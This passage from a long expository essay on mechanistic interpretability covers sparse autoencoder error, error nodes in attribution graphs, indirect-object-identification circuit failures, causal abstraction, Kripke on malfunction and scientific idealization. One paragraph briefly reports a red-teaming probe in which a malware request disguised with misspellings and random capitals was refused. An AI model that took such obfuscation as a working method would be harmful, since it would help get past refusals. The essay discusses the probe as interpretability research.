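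activity = weighted sum of active features + error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated whether this error has any structure. They used published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tried to predict the error from the model's activity with a linear formula. Pure noise would have been unpredictable, but the formula accounted for 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's size. Predicting both size and direction was harder, with success ranging from 15 to 72 percent depending on the autoencoder. Small and large autoencoders also tended to have high error on the same tokens.

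The linearly predictable part of the error suggests that the autoencoder largely fails to capture some directions in the activity. This error looks like the result of missing parts, and it shrinks as autoencoders get larger and learn more features.

The part that the formula could not predict, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models across autoencoders of very different sizes, provided they used about the same number of features per token. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on this part alone, it left 59 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the predictable part. The features it learned were also somewhat harder to interpret. A better procedure for choosing features reduced the total error but had almost no effect on the unpredictable part.

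The unpredictable part of the error affects the model's output, so it is not just noise. Replacing the activity with the autoencoder's approximation worsens the model's predictions, and Engels and colleagues found that adding back either part of the error improved them again, roughly in proportion to that part's size. They suggest that the unpredictable part may consist of nonlinear transformations of features, which autoencoders of this design might never learn. If so, part of the residual error comes from the assumption that activity is a sum of separate features, and a bigger dictionary would not remove it.

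Engels and colleagues cite an earlier finding that autoencoder errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later work found that this difference disappeared when the comparison used changes in the direction from one real activity vector to another. The earlier result therefore depended on the choice of comparison, perhaps because the model is unusually insensitive to random directions.

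### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) include the error in the circuit itself. They replaced a model's MLP blocks with a large set of features that are easier to interpret. The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model produced the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The sample was fairly hard, since it included only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement's reconstruction error averaged about 11.5 percent for the research model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

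To explain the output on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing activity back as error nodes and copy the attention patterns from the original run. They then draw an attribution graph, whose arrows show how strongly each feature affects later features and the output. With the error nodes in place, the output matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

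An error node has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, so it influences the result but the graph does not show where it came from. The useful measure is therefore how much of the result depends on error nodes. In one example graph, 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced to the words of the prompt without passing through an error node. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit when only some of a feature's inputs are explained, was 80 percent.

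Error nodes can hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware disguised with misspellings and random capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the prompt.

Other gaps do not show up as error nodes. The graphs take the attention patterns as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph for this prompt shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier, not that the model attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". An explanation can therefore have few error nodes and still leave out the main step.

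Intervening on the features tests a replacement better than checking its output. Ameisen and colleagues altered features in the original model and in the replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that even a replacement with no error on its training data might work by a different mechanism and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

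Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that the published examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter estimate is a rough judgement of how often they learned something, so it can't be compared directly with a faithfulness score or a reconstruction error.

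An example from Lindsey and colleagues shows how hard it can be to classify what a circuit leaves unexplained. When the language model writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" are often active before it begins the second line. Intervening on these features changes how the line ends, which suggests that the model plans ahead. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The replacement model may have lacked the right features for the other poems, in which case planning could still be the general explanation. Or the language model may not always plan, in which case it has at least two ways of writing a rhyme.

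### Prompts where the algorithm should fail

Another way to investigate a remainder is to choose inputs on which the algorithm makes an unusual prediction. Wang and colleagues did this with their circuit for indirect object identification. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by eliminating the one that occurs twice, it should have trouble when both names occur twice. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause about John. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was only 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not in itself cause the errors.

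The result supports the idea that the model relies on repetition. But the three-step algorithm removes both names from such a prompt and has nothing left to output, while the model still preferred the correct name more than three quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully understand this behavior. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which could not happen with the prompts they had used to find the circuit.

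Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on its own with prompts of this type. In one version both names occur twice. In another, the right name occurs three times and the wrong one twice. They compared the average logit differences of the circuit and the whole model on 200 prompts of each kind:

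| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong name repeated | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's performance dropped, as expected, but the circuit's barely did, so the circuit ended up performing much better than the model. If the circuit carried out the three steps, it should have failed.

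Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit's excellent performance was an artefact of the ablation used in the test. The original circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary", because ordinary prompts don't contain one. The test therefore ablates any connections from the second "Mary", so the circuit cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated and always suppresses "John". In the intact model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

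They then looked for the circuit that the model uses on these prompts, and it contained the same 26 heads. For prompts with both names twice, the original 110 connections needed only 10 more, all from the second "Mary". For the other version, they added 20. The circuit-to-model ratios fell to 0.765 and 0.778, so the repaired circuits no longer outperform the model, but they still miss part of what it does.

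So the heads do the same jobs as before, and there is no sign of a separate mechanism for the new prompts. The description of the algorithm needs changing, though. The model seems to suppress repeated names to varying degrees instead of deleting them, and to output the name it suppresses less. Where only one name is repeated, this gives the same answer as deletion. The three-step algorithm would then approximate the model's real procedure roughly as o3 approximates the full formula in the logic task. It would be correct for a limited range of inputs because something that matters elsewhere makes no difference there. Nainani and colleagues have only part of the fuller account. They found that the model does better if the right name comes first, and that one of the previous token heads favours whichever name appeared earlier, but they left the details of how the model chooses between the names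 to later work.

### Circuits tested on each other's prompts

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reported a much larger set of such tests in 2026. It used 32 variants of four tasks (indirect object identification, entity binding, addition and continuing repeated sequences), made by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. The researchers found a circuit for each variant automatically and checked whether it also worked on related variants. They compared 136 pairs of circuits across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. Four of those seven pairs came from indirect object identification and three from entity binding. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred in both directions.

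The differences could be large. In Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. This fits the evidence from Gemma that an item's position in the list affects how a model finds the answer.

However, a failure to transfer does not always mean the model uses a different mechanism. The circuit of Wang and colleagues also matched the model poorly on prompts with two repeated names, and it needed only a few more connections to the same heads. One-way transfer could often have a similar explanation, with one circuit containing most of what the other needs and something extra. The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are better evidence of different mechanisms. Their circuits also overlapped less, sharing a median of 45 percent of their edges, compared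 with about 55 percent for the other pairs. But even these circuits might carry out the same algorithm with partly different components.

A circuit can also have a high faithfulness score when it combines two mechanisms. In one experiment, researchers built a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as circuits found for each task separately. The separate circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task, and most of the combined circuit's edges came from only one of the two. Anyone who inferred a single algorithm from the combined circuit would have been misled, even though it left little of the behaviour unexplained.

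As a remedy, the researchers propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one before looking for a circuit. Unlike the procedure of Li and colleagues, this doesn't require a hypothesis about the algorithm. The grouping separated different tasks cleanly, and it largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the circuits it produced were not consistently more distinct than those from a random division of the prompts.

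## Implementation: exact match, near match and malfunction

Experiments can show where an algorithm fails to predict a network. Whether the network runs the algorithm despite those failures depends on what counts as running an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an exact definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and discuss a network that narrowly fails to meet it.

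### The exact definition

The definition compares two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are the activities of its units, and an algorithm can also be written as a causal model. The running example, called M, is the pair-matching algorithm from the shapes task with 0s and 1s in place of shapes. B1 is 1 if the inputs A1 and A2 match, B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 match, and the output C is 1 if B1 equals B2. Otherwise each is 0.

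Let L be a network and H an algorithm. A map τ translates each state of L into a state of H, and a second map ω translates each intervention on L into an intervention on H. The two models match if this equation holds for every permitted intervention i:

τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i)

One can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The match is exact only if both routes give the same result for every intervention. Mathematicians then say that the two routes commute.

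The simplest way to construct τ is to sort the network's units into groups, one for each variable in the algorithm, and give each group a rule that converts its activity into that variable's value. The description omits units that belong to no group. An algorithm that matches the network under such a τ is a constructive abstraction of the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a tiny hand-built network, simplified from one in Geiger and colleagues. Two of its units compare A1 with A2. One computes how far A1 exceeds A2 and the other how far A2 exceeds A1, and each shows zero instead of a negative result. The two units have equal activity only when the inputs match, so equal activity means that B1 is 1. Two more units do the same for the second pair and B2. The next layer has no counterpart in M. If g1 and g2 are the gaps between the inputs in each pair, the network's output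 is

|g1 − g2| − 0.99 × (g1 + g2)

with negative results again set to zero. An output of zero means that C is 1. When both pairs match, the output is 0. When only one matches, it is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so C is 0. When neither matches, the formula gives −1.98, which becomes 0, so C is 1 again.

M is an exact match for this network even though it omits a whole layer and the fact that the network separates the two answers by a margin of only 0.01. The definition allows an algorithm to leave things out, as long as everything it includes is correct.

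Trained networks rarely divide into such tidy groups. When researchers trained a network on the pair-matching task, they could not find M in any grouping of neurons, but they did find it after rotating one layer's activity space so that each new variable was a mixture of neurons. This is allowed under the full definition, in which a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under some permitted redescription of its variables, called a translation. There must be limits on which translations are permitted, because without them nearly every network would implement every algorithm.

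### One exception

The following table gives M's output for all 16 inputs.

| First pair | Second pair 0,0 | Second pair 0,1 | Second pair 1,0 | Second pair 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0,1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows M except that it treats one pair of different inputs as the same. Suppose it does this when the second pair is 0,1. Its output is then the opposite of M's on all four of the 16 inputs that contain this second pair. An amended algorithm, M*, matches the network exactly. It replaces B2 with B2*, which is also 1 when the second pair is 0,1. Under the definition, the network implements M* and, strictly speaking, does not implement M.

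In this small case the verdict seems right. B2* is 0 only when A3 is 1 and A4 is 0, so it only checks whether A3 is no greater than A4. M* is about as simple as M and makes better predictions. The verdict is less convincing with three shapes as inputs, because B2* would have to mean something like "the shapes are the same, or a triangle comes before a square", which sounds like a faulty version of M.

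A second kind of network disagrees with M on a single input, say 0,1,0,1, where it answers 0 instead of 1. No rules for B1, B2 and C can reproduce this, because B1 would need three values (for matching pairs, for 0,1 and for 1,0) and has only two. An exact algorithm therefore needs something extra, such as a variable that detects this input and reverses the answer. Neither kind of network implements M under the definition, and neither does one that disagrees with M almost everywhere.

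Sometimes changing the rules isn't enough to produce an exact match. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of a chain in which X1 sets X2 and X2 sets X3. If the high-level model treats X1 and X3 together as one variable and X2 as another, each variable affects the other. No high-level model with these two variables can match the chain without a loop, and the paper's definition of a causal model excludes loops. The same problem could arise if someone merged an early and a late attention head into one variable while a head between them carried another, and they would need a different grouping to fix it.

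Geiger, Harding and Icard soften the verdict against M in a footnote, where they note that their theory extends naturally to approximate abstraction. They describe the issue as an old question in the philosophy of science about when an approximation explains better than a more accurate account. They also mention reasons for ascribing M anyway. M may be simpler and more useful for prediction, and a larger system containing the network might treat the exception as an error and correct it.

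They also distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. One of their circuits computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, while a separate variable compares the first pair and affects nothing. A contrived enough translation turns this circuit into M, so the circuit technically implements M, but they concede that one might not want to explain an agent's success that way. If so, an exact match doesn't guarantee a good explanation, and a slightly inexact match may still explain a lot.

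On the strict definition, the first premise of the argument from inexactness is true, because a network must match an algorithm without exception to run it. But the network's failure to run M matters less if M may still be the best explanation of what the network does.

### Tolerating some error

Beckers and colleagues replace the exact match with a distance. They compare the results of the two routes and call the algorithm an approximate abstraction if the distance between them stays within a tolerance, α. A tolerance of zero gives back the exact definition. They offer several ways to measure the distance for a whole model:

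- The worst-case error is the largest error on any input under any permitted intervention.
- The expected error averages over inputs according to how likely each one is, and then takes the intervention with the highest average.
- The chance of a large error is the probability that the error reaches a chosen size, again for the least favourable intervention.

These measures can give very different results, as with the network that differs from M only on 0,1,0,1. Here the error is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they agree, and we intervene only on B1 and B2. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the expected error is 1/16, but the worst-case error is 1. If the exceptional input makes up half of what the network receives in practice, the expected error rises to 1/2, although the network is unchanged.

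Averages can also hide differences between descriptions. Suppose one description gets a model's logit difference wrong by 0.1 on every prompt, while another is exact on 95 percent of prompts and wrong by 2 on the rest. Both have an average error of 0.1, but only the second is ever badly wrong.

In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the average error doesn't match any individual case. The low-level model adds whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten, so comparing them requires rounding every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, the high-level model gives 10 + 20 = 30, which agrees with the true sum, 37, rounded down. For 17 + 25 it also gives 30, but the true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40. The error is 0 for the 55 out of 100 combinations of last digits that add up to less than ten and 10 for the other 45, so the average is 4.5. Anyone who looked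 at individual sums would soon notice that the high-level model leaves out carrying, but they couldn't tell this from the average alone.

Sampling makes rare failures even easier to miss. Méloux and colleagues propose an averaged error score that also checks the intermediate variables and the parts an explanation leaves out, and they report that it can stabilize after as few as 30 sampled interventions. That may be enough to estimate an average, but 30 random samples have about a 74 percent chance of missing a failure that affects one intervention in 100.

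Beckers and colleagues let the user choose how to measure distance, because researchers care about different things. Someone who doesn't care about one of the variables can give it no weight. But two researchers with different interests could then disagree about which algorithm the same network runs, without either making a mistake.

A tolerance also needs a cutoff, and nothing about the network favours 5 percent over 10 percent. That alone doesn't rule out using a tolerance, because many useful words, such as "bald", have no sharp boundary. A more serious problem is that a tolerance allows too many algorithms. For the network with one exceptional input, a tolerance of one disagreement in 16 allows the network's own table of outputs and the 16 tables that differ from it in one place. M's table is one of these 17, so something other than the tolerance has to explain why the network runs M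 and not an algorithm that produces one of the other tables.

Suppose each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level variables, as in a constructive abstraction. Beckers and colleagues prove that a near match for the real low-level model is then always an exact match for some other low-level model, which has the same variables but different rules. M would therefore be exactly true of an imaginary network. This is no evidence for M, because the theorem holds however large the error is and doesn't limit how much the imaginary network's rules differ from the real one's. Bad algorithms also exactly match some imaginary network.

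### Restricting the inputs

Another way to keep M is to narrow the claim. "The network implements M on every input except 0,1,0,1" is exactly true, so it needs no tolerance for error. It also fits the formal account, which already refers to permitted interventions. Beckers and colleagues observe that excluding rare low-level cases is often the purpose of an abstraction. The ideal gas law may be meant only for gases in equilibrium. Similarly, people who set a room to 70°F do not normally consider the possibility of superheating one corner and freezing the rest to reach that average.

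However, a restriction chosen only to remove the failures can make almost any network pass. A network that always outputs 1 agrees with M on eight of the 16 inputs, so it passes if the claim covers only those inputs and only the network's outputs. A swap can expose the mismatch. For example, M outputs 1 both for the base input 0,0,0,0, where both pairs match, and for the source input 0,1,0,1, where neither does. Copying B1 from the source into the base changes M's output to 0, but the network still outputs 1. A restricted claim should therefore at least cover swaps that change M's output.

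We should also be able to state the claim's limits without consulting the list of failures. Equilibrium meets this condition. So does the rule from the entity-binding experiment on Gemma that the model finds names by position near the ends of a list. Anyone can check where the name in question is in the list before running the model. "Every input except 0,1,0,1" is accurate but doesn't help us predict where the next exception will be.

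### Choosing the simpler algorithm

Simplicity is a better criterion than tolerance for picking M out of the 17 tables, because most of them have no short description. But simplicity alone isn't enough, because "Always answer 1" is simpler than M. One also has to weigh simplicity against error on a common scale, such as the number of bits needed to state each. Simplicity also depends on the inputs and the vocabulary. B2* is an ordinary comparison when the inputs are 0s and 1s, but a clumsy list of cases when they are shapes.

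It is also unclear why simplicity would make M the algorithm that the network really runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer a partial answer, citing evidence that neural networks, like people, learn and generalise in ways that favour compressible solutions. If so, a simple algorithm that fits the known cases is more likely to fit new ones. This is a good reason to rely on M for untested inputs, but it does not help with 0,1,0,1, where we know M is wrong.

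### Faulty calculators

People accept exceptions in ordinary machines. If a calculator has a worn contact and shows a 3 wherever it should show an 8, its owner will say that it adds but has a fault, not that it flawlessly computes a strange function. If networks can malfunction in the same way, an exception need not count against M.

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that physical facts about a machine cannot settle what counts as a malfunction. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a running program, but the argument applies to calculators too:

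1. Every physical machine has limited memory and eventually breaks down, so none gives the correct product for every pair of numbers.
2. The machine's outputs therefore fit functions other than multiplication. One of them, "nultiplication", gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise.
3. One might reply that the machine would always give the product if it did not malfunction. But to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics doesn't say what a machine is supposed to do.
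4. Physical facts can settle whether the machine is malfunctioning as a multiplier, and whether it is malfunctioning as a nultiplier. They cannot settle which of the two it is.

Whether a calculator is working properly depends on what its designers intended. A machine that had fallen from the sky would have no designers, so there would be no fact about whether it was working properly.

Kripke had published a better-known version in 1982, about a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. All her past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists facts that Kripke considered and rejected as evidence that she means addition, including that she is disposed to give the sum, that she is a machine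 that embodies addition, and that addition is the simpler hypothesis.

A finite person or machine has no disposition to respond to numbers that are too large for it, so its dispositions don't settle those cases. A separate problem is that people are disposed to get some sums wrong. A network with an exceptional input raises this second problem. Quaddition differs from addition only on sums that the person has never done, but M and M* differ on inputs that researchers can easily try, and on those inputs the network matches M*.

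Interpretability researchers can examine a network's internals as well as its outputs. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour might conform equally to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and to a rule about slitted and round pupils. Budding distinguishes conforming to a rule from tacitly knowing it, which requires an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. Interventions can reveal such a structure and so rule out many rival algorithms. But they won't remove the exception, because the better researchers understand the network's internals, the more certain they will be that it really treats 0,1,0,1 differently.

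Jared Warren tries to solve the problem of error by appealing to normal conditions. On his view, someone means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in nearly all normal situations, where drink, exhaustion and so on don't interfere. As she answers more questions, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones should approach zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that she might mean some other function and be answering incorrectly, and that it is hard to rule this out without assuming that she means addition.

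Warren's proposal would not help M in any case. The exceptional network makes its mistake every time under normal conditions. If the inputs are equally common, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones settles at 1 to 15 rather than approaching zero.

The worn contact in the faulty calculator is a departure from the way the calculator was built, whereas the exception is part of the network that training produced. Nothing in the network has worn out, and the hardware correctly carries out every multiplication that the weights specify. An error in the computer's memory that altered a weight would be a malfunction like the calculator's.

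*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual definition of computing a function, when applied to physical machines, can escape Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. Another reply draws on David Lewis's proposal that some properties are more natural than others. On this view, addition is a better candidate than quaddition for what someone intends, because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. By the same reasoning, M is the better candidate for the network, because it treats every pair alike. But Paul Boghossian, quoted in the encyclopedia entry, doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both properties in nature and mathematical functions. Lewis's idea also works best where the evidence leaves the choice open, and the evidence about the exceptional network does not.

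### Competence and misrepresentation

Psychologists and linguists often separate competence, a person's general ability, from performance, which also reflects slips, distraction and limited memory. Someone who knows how to add can still get a sum wrong when tired. Perhaps M describes the network's competence and the exception belongs to its performance.

This claim is testable if competence has consequences for new cases. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes and two faces are alike in that both pairs match or neither does. Geiger, Harding and Icard would test whether the child runs M by replacing the faces with arrows that point up or down. A child who runs M and can tell the arrows apart should need no new procedure. If the child fails, the original test missed the relevant competence, and the child at best recognises sameness within a limited domain. They cite evidence that similar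 reasoning works for language models, where researchers who have located an algorithm's variables inside a model can better predict whether the model will solve an unusual variant of the task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

Without an independent check, however, anyone could dismiss any failure as a matter of performance. Interventions provide that check, and they separate the two exceptional networks that the strict definition treats alike. In the network that classifies 0,1 as a match, the units for B2 end up in the state that normally means "same". If a researcher sets them to the state for "different", the answer becomes correct, so the last step of M works and the mistake comes from one false value earlier on. In the network with the extra detector, the units for B1 and B2 are already in the right states when the input is 0,1,0,1, and the answer is still wrong. Setting those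 units to the values they should have under M changes nothing, so M with one false value cannot explain this mistake.

We would naturally say that the first network misrepresents 0,1 as a matching pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for a part of a system to represent something: the part carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can misrepresent the thing. The third condition is a problem for anyone who insists on M*, because under M* the units for B2 represent "the same, or 0,1" and are never wrong. If researchers amended the algorithm to fit every departure, a network could never misrepresent anything in normal operation. Describing a network as misrepresenting something therefore depends on sometimes preferring a less accurate algorithm.

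This counts in M's favour only if the units represent something. Someone who doubts that they do can accept M* and drop the word "misrepresent". The argument also doesn't determine which less accurate algorithm to prefer, since several might each attribute a different error to the network.

### Training as a source of norms

If physical facts don't determine what a network is supposed to do, perhaps its history does. The developers of a trained network chose an objective, and training adjusted the weights whenever the outputs fell short of it. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest something similar for systems that correct their own errors. If the larger system treats the exceptional output as a mistake and tends to correct it, M serves as an ideal towards which the network is moving.

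This answers Kripke better than dispositions alone can, because it explains why the answer on 0,1,0,1 counts as wrong. It also suggests an experiment, which is to continue the training and see whether the exception disappears while the rest of M stays in place.

But training sets a standard only for the network's outputs. A network that compares the pairs and one that counts the 1s both fully meet that standard, because C is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even. For example, both answer 1 for 0,1,0,1, as the labels require. The standard therefore supports M as a description of the task but leaves open whether the network uses M.

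The standard may also be missing or differ from ours. After training stops, the network may no longer be corrected, and the training data cover only some inputs, so the gap that Kripke identified returns for the rest. A language model's basic objective is to predict text, so where the text contains a common arithmetical mistake, training rewards the model for repeating it. A model that gave the correct sum would do worse on that objective, even though we would count its answer as better.

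Even with a perfect source of norms, we could not count most of the residual error in circuit research as malfunction, because much of it arises when the network answers correctly. Li and colleagues found many failed swaps in the logic task and in Gemma, although both networks answered nearly every question correctly. The networks reached the right answers by means that the proposed algorithms omit or get wrong.

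Appealing to malfunction has odd results for the indirect object identification circuit. On prompts where both names occur twice, the three-step algorithm gives no answer, but GPT-2 small is usually right. If we judged the model by the algorithm, those correct answers would be malfunctions. The wrong answers can't be excused as malfunctions either, since they are more frequent on these prompts, which is some evidence for the algorithm.

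Failures on swap tests are especially hard to describe as malfunctions, because in the most demanding swaps the algorithm predicts a wrong answer for the base input. A network that fails such a test has often given the correct answer for that input, perhaps because a backup component compensated for the one the researchers altered.

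## Idealization: deliberate falsehoods and whether circuits contain them

When a network doesn't behave as a circuit describes, one can say that the description is wrong, rather than that the network malfunctioned, and argue that the error does no harm. Physicists explain how real gases behave by treating the molecules as points that never interact, though no gas is like that. Perhaps a circuit with errors can likewise explain a network.

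### The pendulum

In school physics, the time a pendulum takes to swing out and back is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pendulum one metre long, this gives 2.006 seconds. The formula does not mention the colour or mass of the weight on the end, and neither affects the time. This is abstraction by omission, which leaves out detail without saying anything false.

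The width of the swing is also missing from the formula, but it does affect the time. Gravity pulls the weight back towards the middle with a force proportional to the sine of the angle, and the derivation of the formula replaces the sine with the angle itself. The two are almost equal for small angles but not for large ones. The formula is therefore an approximation, meaning an inexact description of the pendulum:

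| Widest angle | Small-angle formula | With first correction | True period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2.006 s | 2.021 s | 2.021 s |
| 45° | 2.006 s | 2.083 s | 2.086 s |
| 90° | 2.006 s | 2.315 s | 2.368 s |

The true period is 0.8 percent longer than the formula gives at 20 degrees and 18 percent longer at 90. The correction comes from a known series, in which θ is the widest angle in radians:

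T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …)

Every term is positive, so each one brings the result closer to the true period. With two corrections, the error at 90 degrees is about 0.4 percent.

In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) uses "idealization" only for a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. Suppose a body falls through thin air. Early in the fall, its speed after t seconds is nearly gt, which is an approximation. If we add that the body falls as it would in a vacuum, we refer to another system, for which gt is exactly right. That system is an idealization. The small-angle pendulum formula is also exact for another system, if we ignore friction. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens worked out that if a pendulum's string wraps against suitably curved plates as it swings, the period is the same at every angle,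 so the formula holds for large swings as well as small ones.

An idealization always yields an approximation, because we can discard the second system and keep the number. But not every approximation yields an idealization. Norton imagines stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The natural candidate for an idealization is an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The cylinder is therefore a poor idealization of very long ellipsoids, even though 2.36 is a good approximation of their ratio.

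Even a good idealization may work only for some properties. In another of Norton's examples, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not how it floats.

### Why scientists keep falsehoods

Norton's definition doesn't mention intention, but many others do. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), defines idealization as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". His three kinds differ in what scientists intend to do with the distortion. Mäki's *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* (2019) gives examples from outside physics, including infinitely large populations and the perfectly just society.

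In Galilean idealization, scientists distort a system to make a problem manageable and expect to remove the distortion later. The pendulum formula is an example, since the series can remove its distortion. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a forum post, treats circuits in a similar way. It sets the goal of understanding networks fully and counts "increasingly simple and rigorously-faithful circuits" as progress. But removing a distortion can be hard. *Deidealization*, which takes its examples from economics, is subtitled "no easy reversals".

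In minimalist idealization, scientists intend to keep the distortion because it helps to show what matters. The philosopher Michael Strevens defends this practice when the distorted factors make no difference to what the model explains. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, explains how the ideal gas law meets this condition. The law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. Physicists can add terms for interactions between molecules, but these terms become vanishingly small at low pressure and high temperature. The law assumes that molecules never interact, which makes it obvious that the interactions are irrelevant under those conditions. At high pressure the interactions matter, and physicists use a different law.

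Multiple-model idealization uses several models that may contradict one another. Chemists, for example, use two incompatible accounts of how electrons hold a molecule together, each of which captures something the other misses.

In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik is more permissive than Strevens and would let scientists distort even factors that make a difference. For example, biologists often assume that a population is infinite, which removes genetic drift, the random change in how common a trait is. They may do this when explaining how natural selection spread a trait, even if drift affected the outcome, as long as it did not overwhelm selection, but not when explaining drift itself. Potochnik accepts a departure from the truth if it is insignificant given the statement's role in the model and the model's purpose.

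This follows from her view of understanding. She argues that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a causal pattern that it embodies and that is relevant to what we want to know. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing changes another, and it may hold only within limits and have exceptions even there. The world contains so many overlapping patterns that we often have to misdescribe some of them to see one clearly.

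Potochnik builds on Catherine Elgin, who holds that some falsehoods contribute to understanding because they are "true enough". Whether a falsehood is true enough depends partly on its role. The claim that molecules do not interact is true enough as an assumption behind the gas law, but not as a theory of what gases are made of.

Other philosophers hold that an explanation must be true, and that idealizations help people find or grasp it but are not part of it. Potochnik replies in *Abandoning Veritism* that scientists keep using the ideal gas law when more accurate equations are available, which is puzzling if they only want truth. She also points out that everyone in this debate agrees that explanations must be accurate to some degree. Defenders of circuits can therefore appeal to either camp, but neither camp will excuse an error just because idealizations are common in science.

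### Omissions and false statements in circuits

A diagram of the indirect object identification circuit leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's attention heads, and it can express either of two claims. If the claim is only that the remaining 26 heads do the jobs described, the diagram merely omits the others. But Méloux and colleagues identify a stronger assumption behind the field, that a sparse subset of the network executes the algorithm. If this means that nothing outside the subset contributes, it is false here, because ablating the other heads lowers the average logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10.

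Mean ablation goes further than omission, because it creates a second system. In the ablated network, a head outside the circuit gives the same output whichever names are in the sentence, although researchers know that its output varies in the real network. Using the ablated network to describe the real one is therefore idealization in both Norton's sense and Weisberg's. Norton explicitly allows part of a system to serve as an idealization of the whole. Researchers can also run the ablated network and measure what it does, which is an advantage over the ideal gas.

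The attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw copy the attention patterns from the original run. For the prompt in question those patterns are exactly right, so the graph only omits how they arose. It becomes false if someone uses it to predict what would happen after a change to an earlier feature. In the real model such a change could alter where later heads attend, but in the graph the patterns stay fixed. (The error nodes in these graphs are an openly labelled gap, so they are an omission too.)

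Researchers also say that a head "looks up" a token or "attends to" it, as if it selected a single item. An attention head actually gives some weight to every token it can see. It computes a score for each one, and the weight on token i is

weight(i) = e^score(i) ÷ sum of e^score over all tokens

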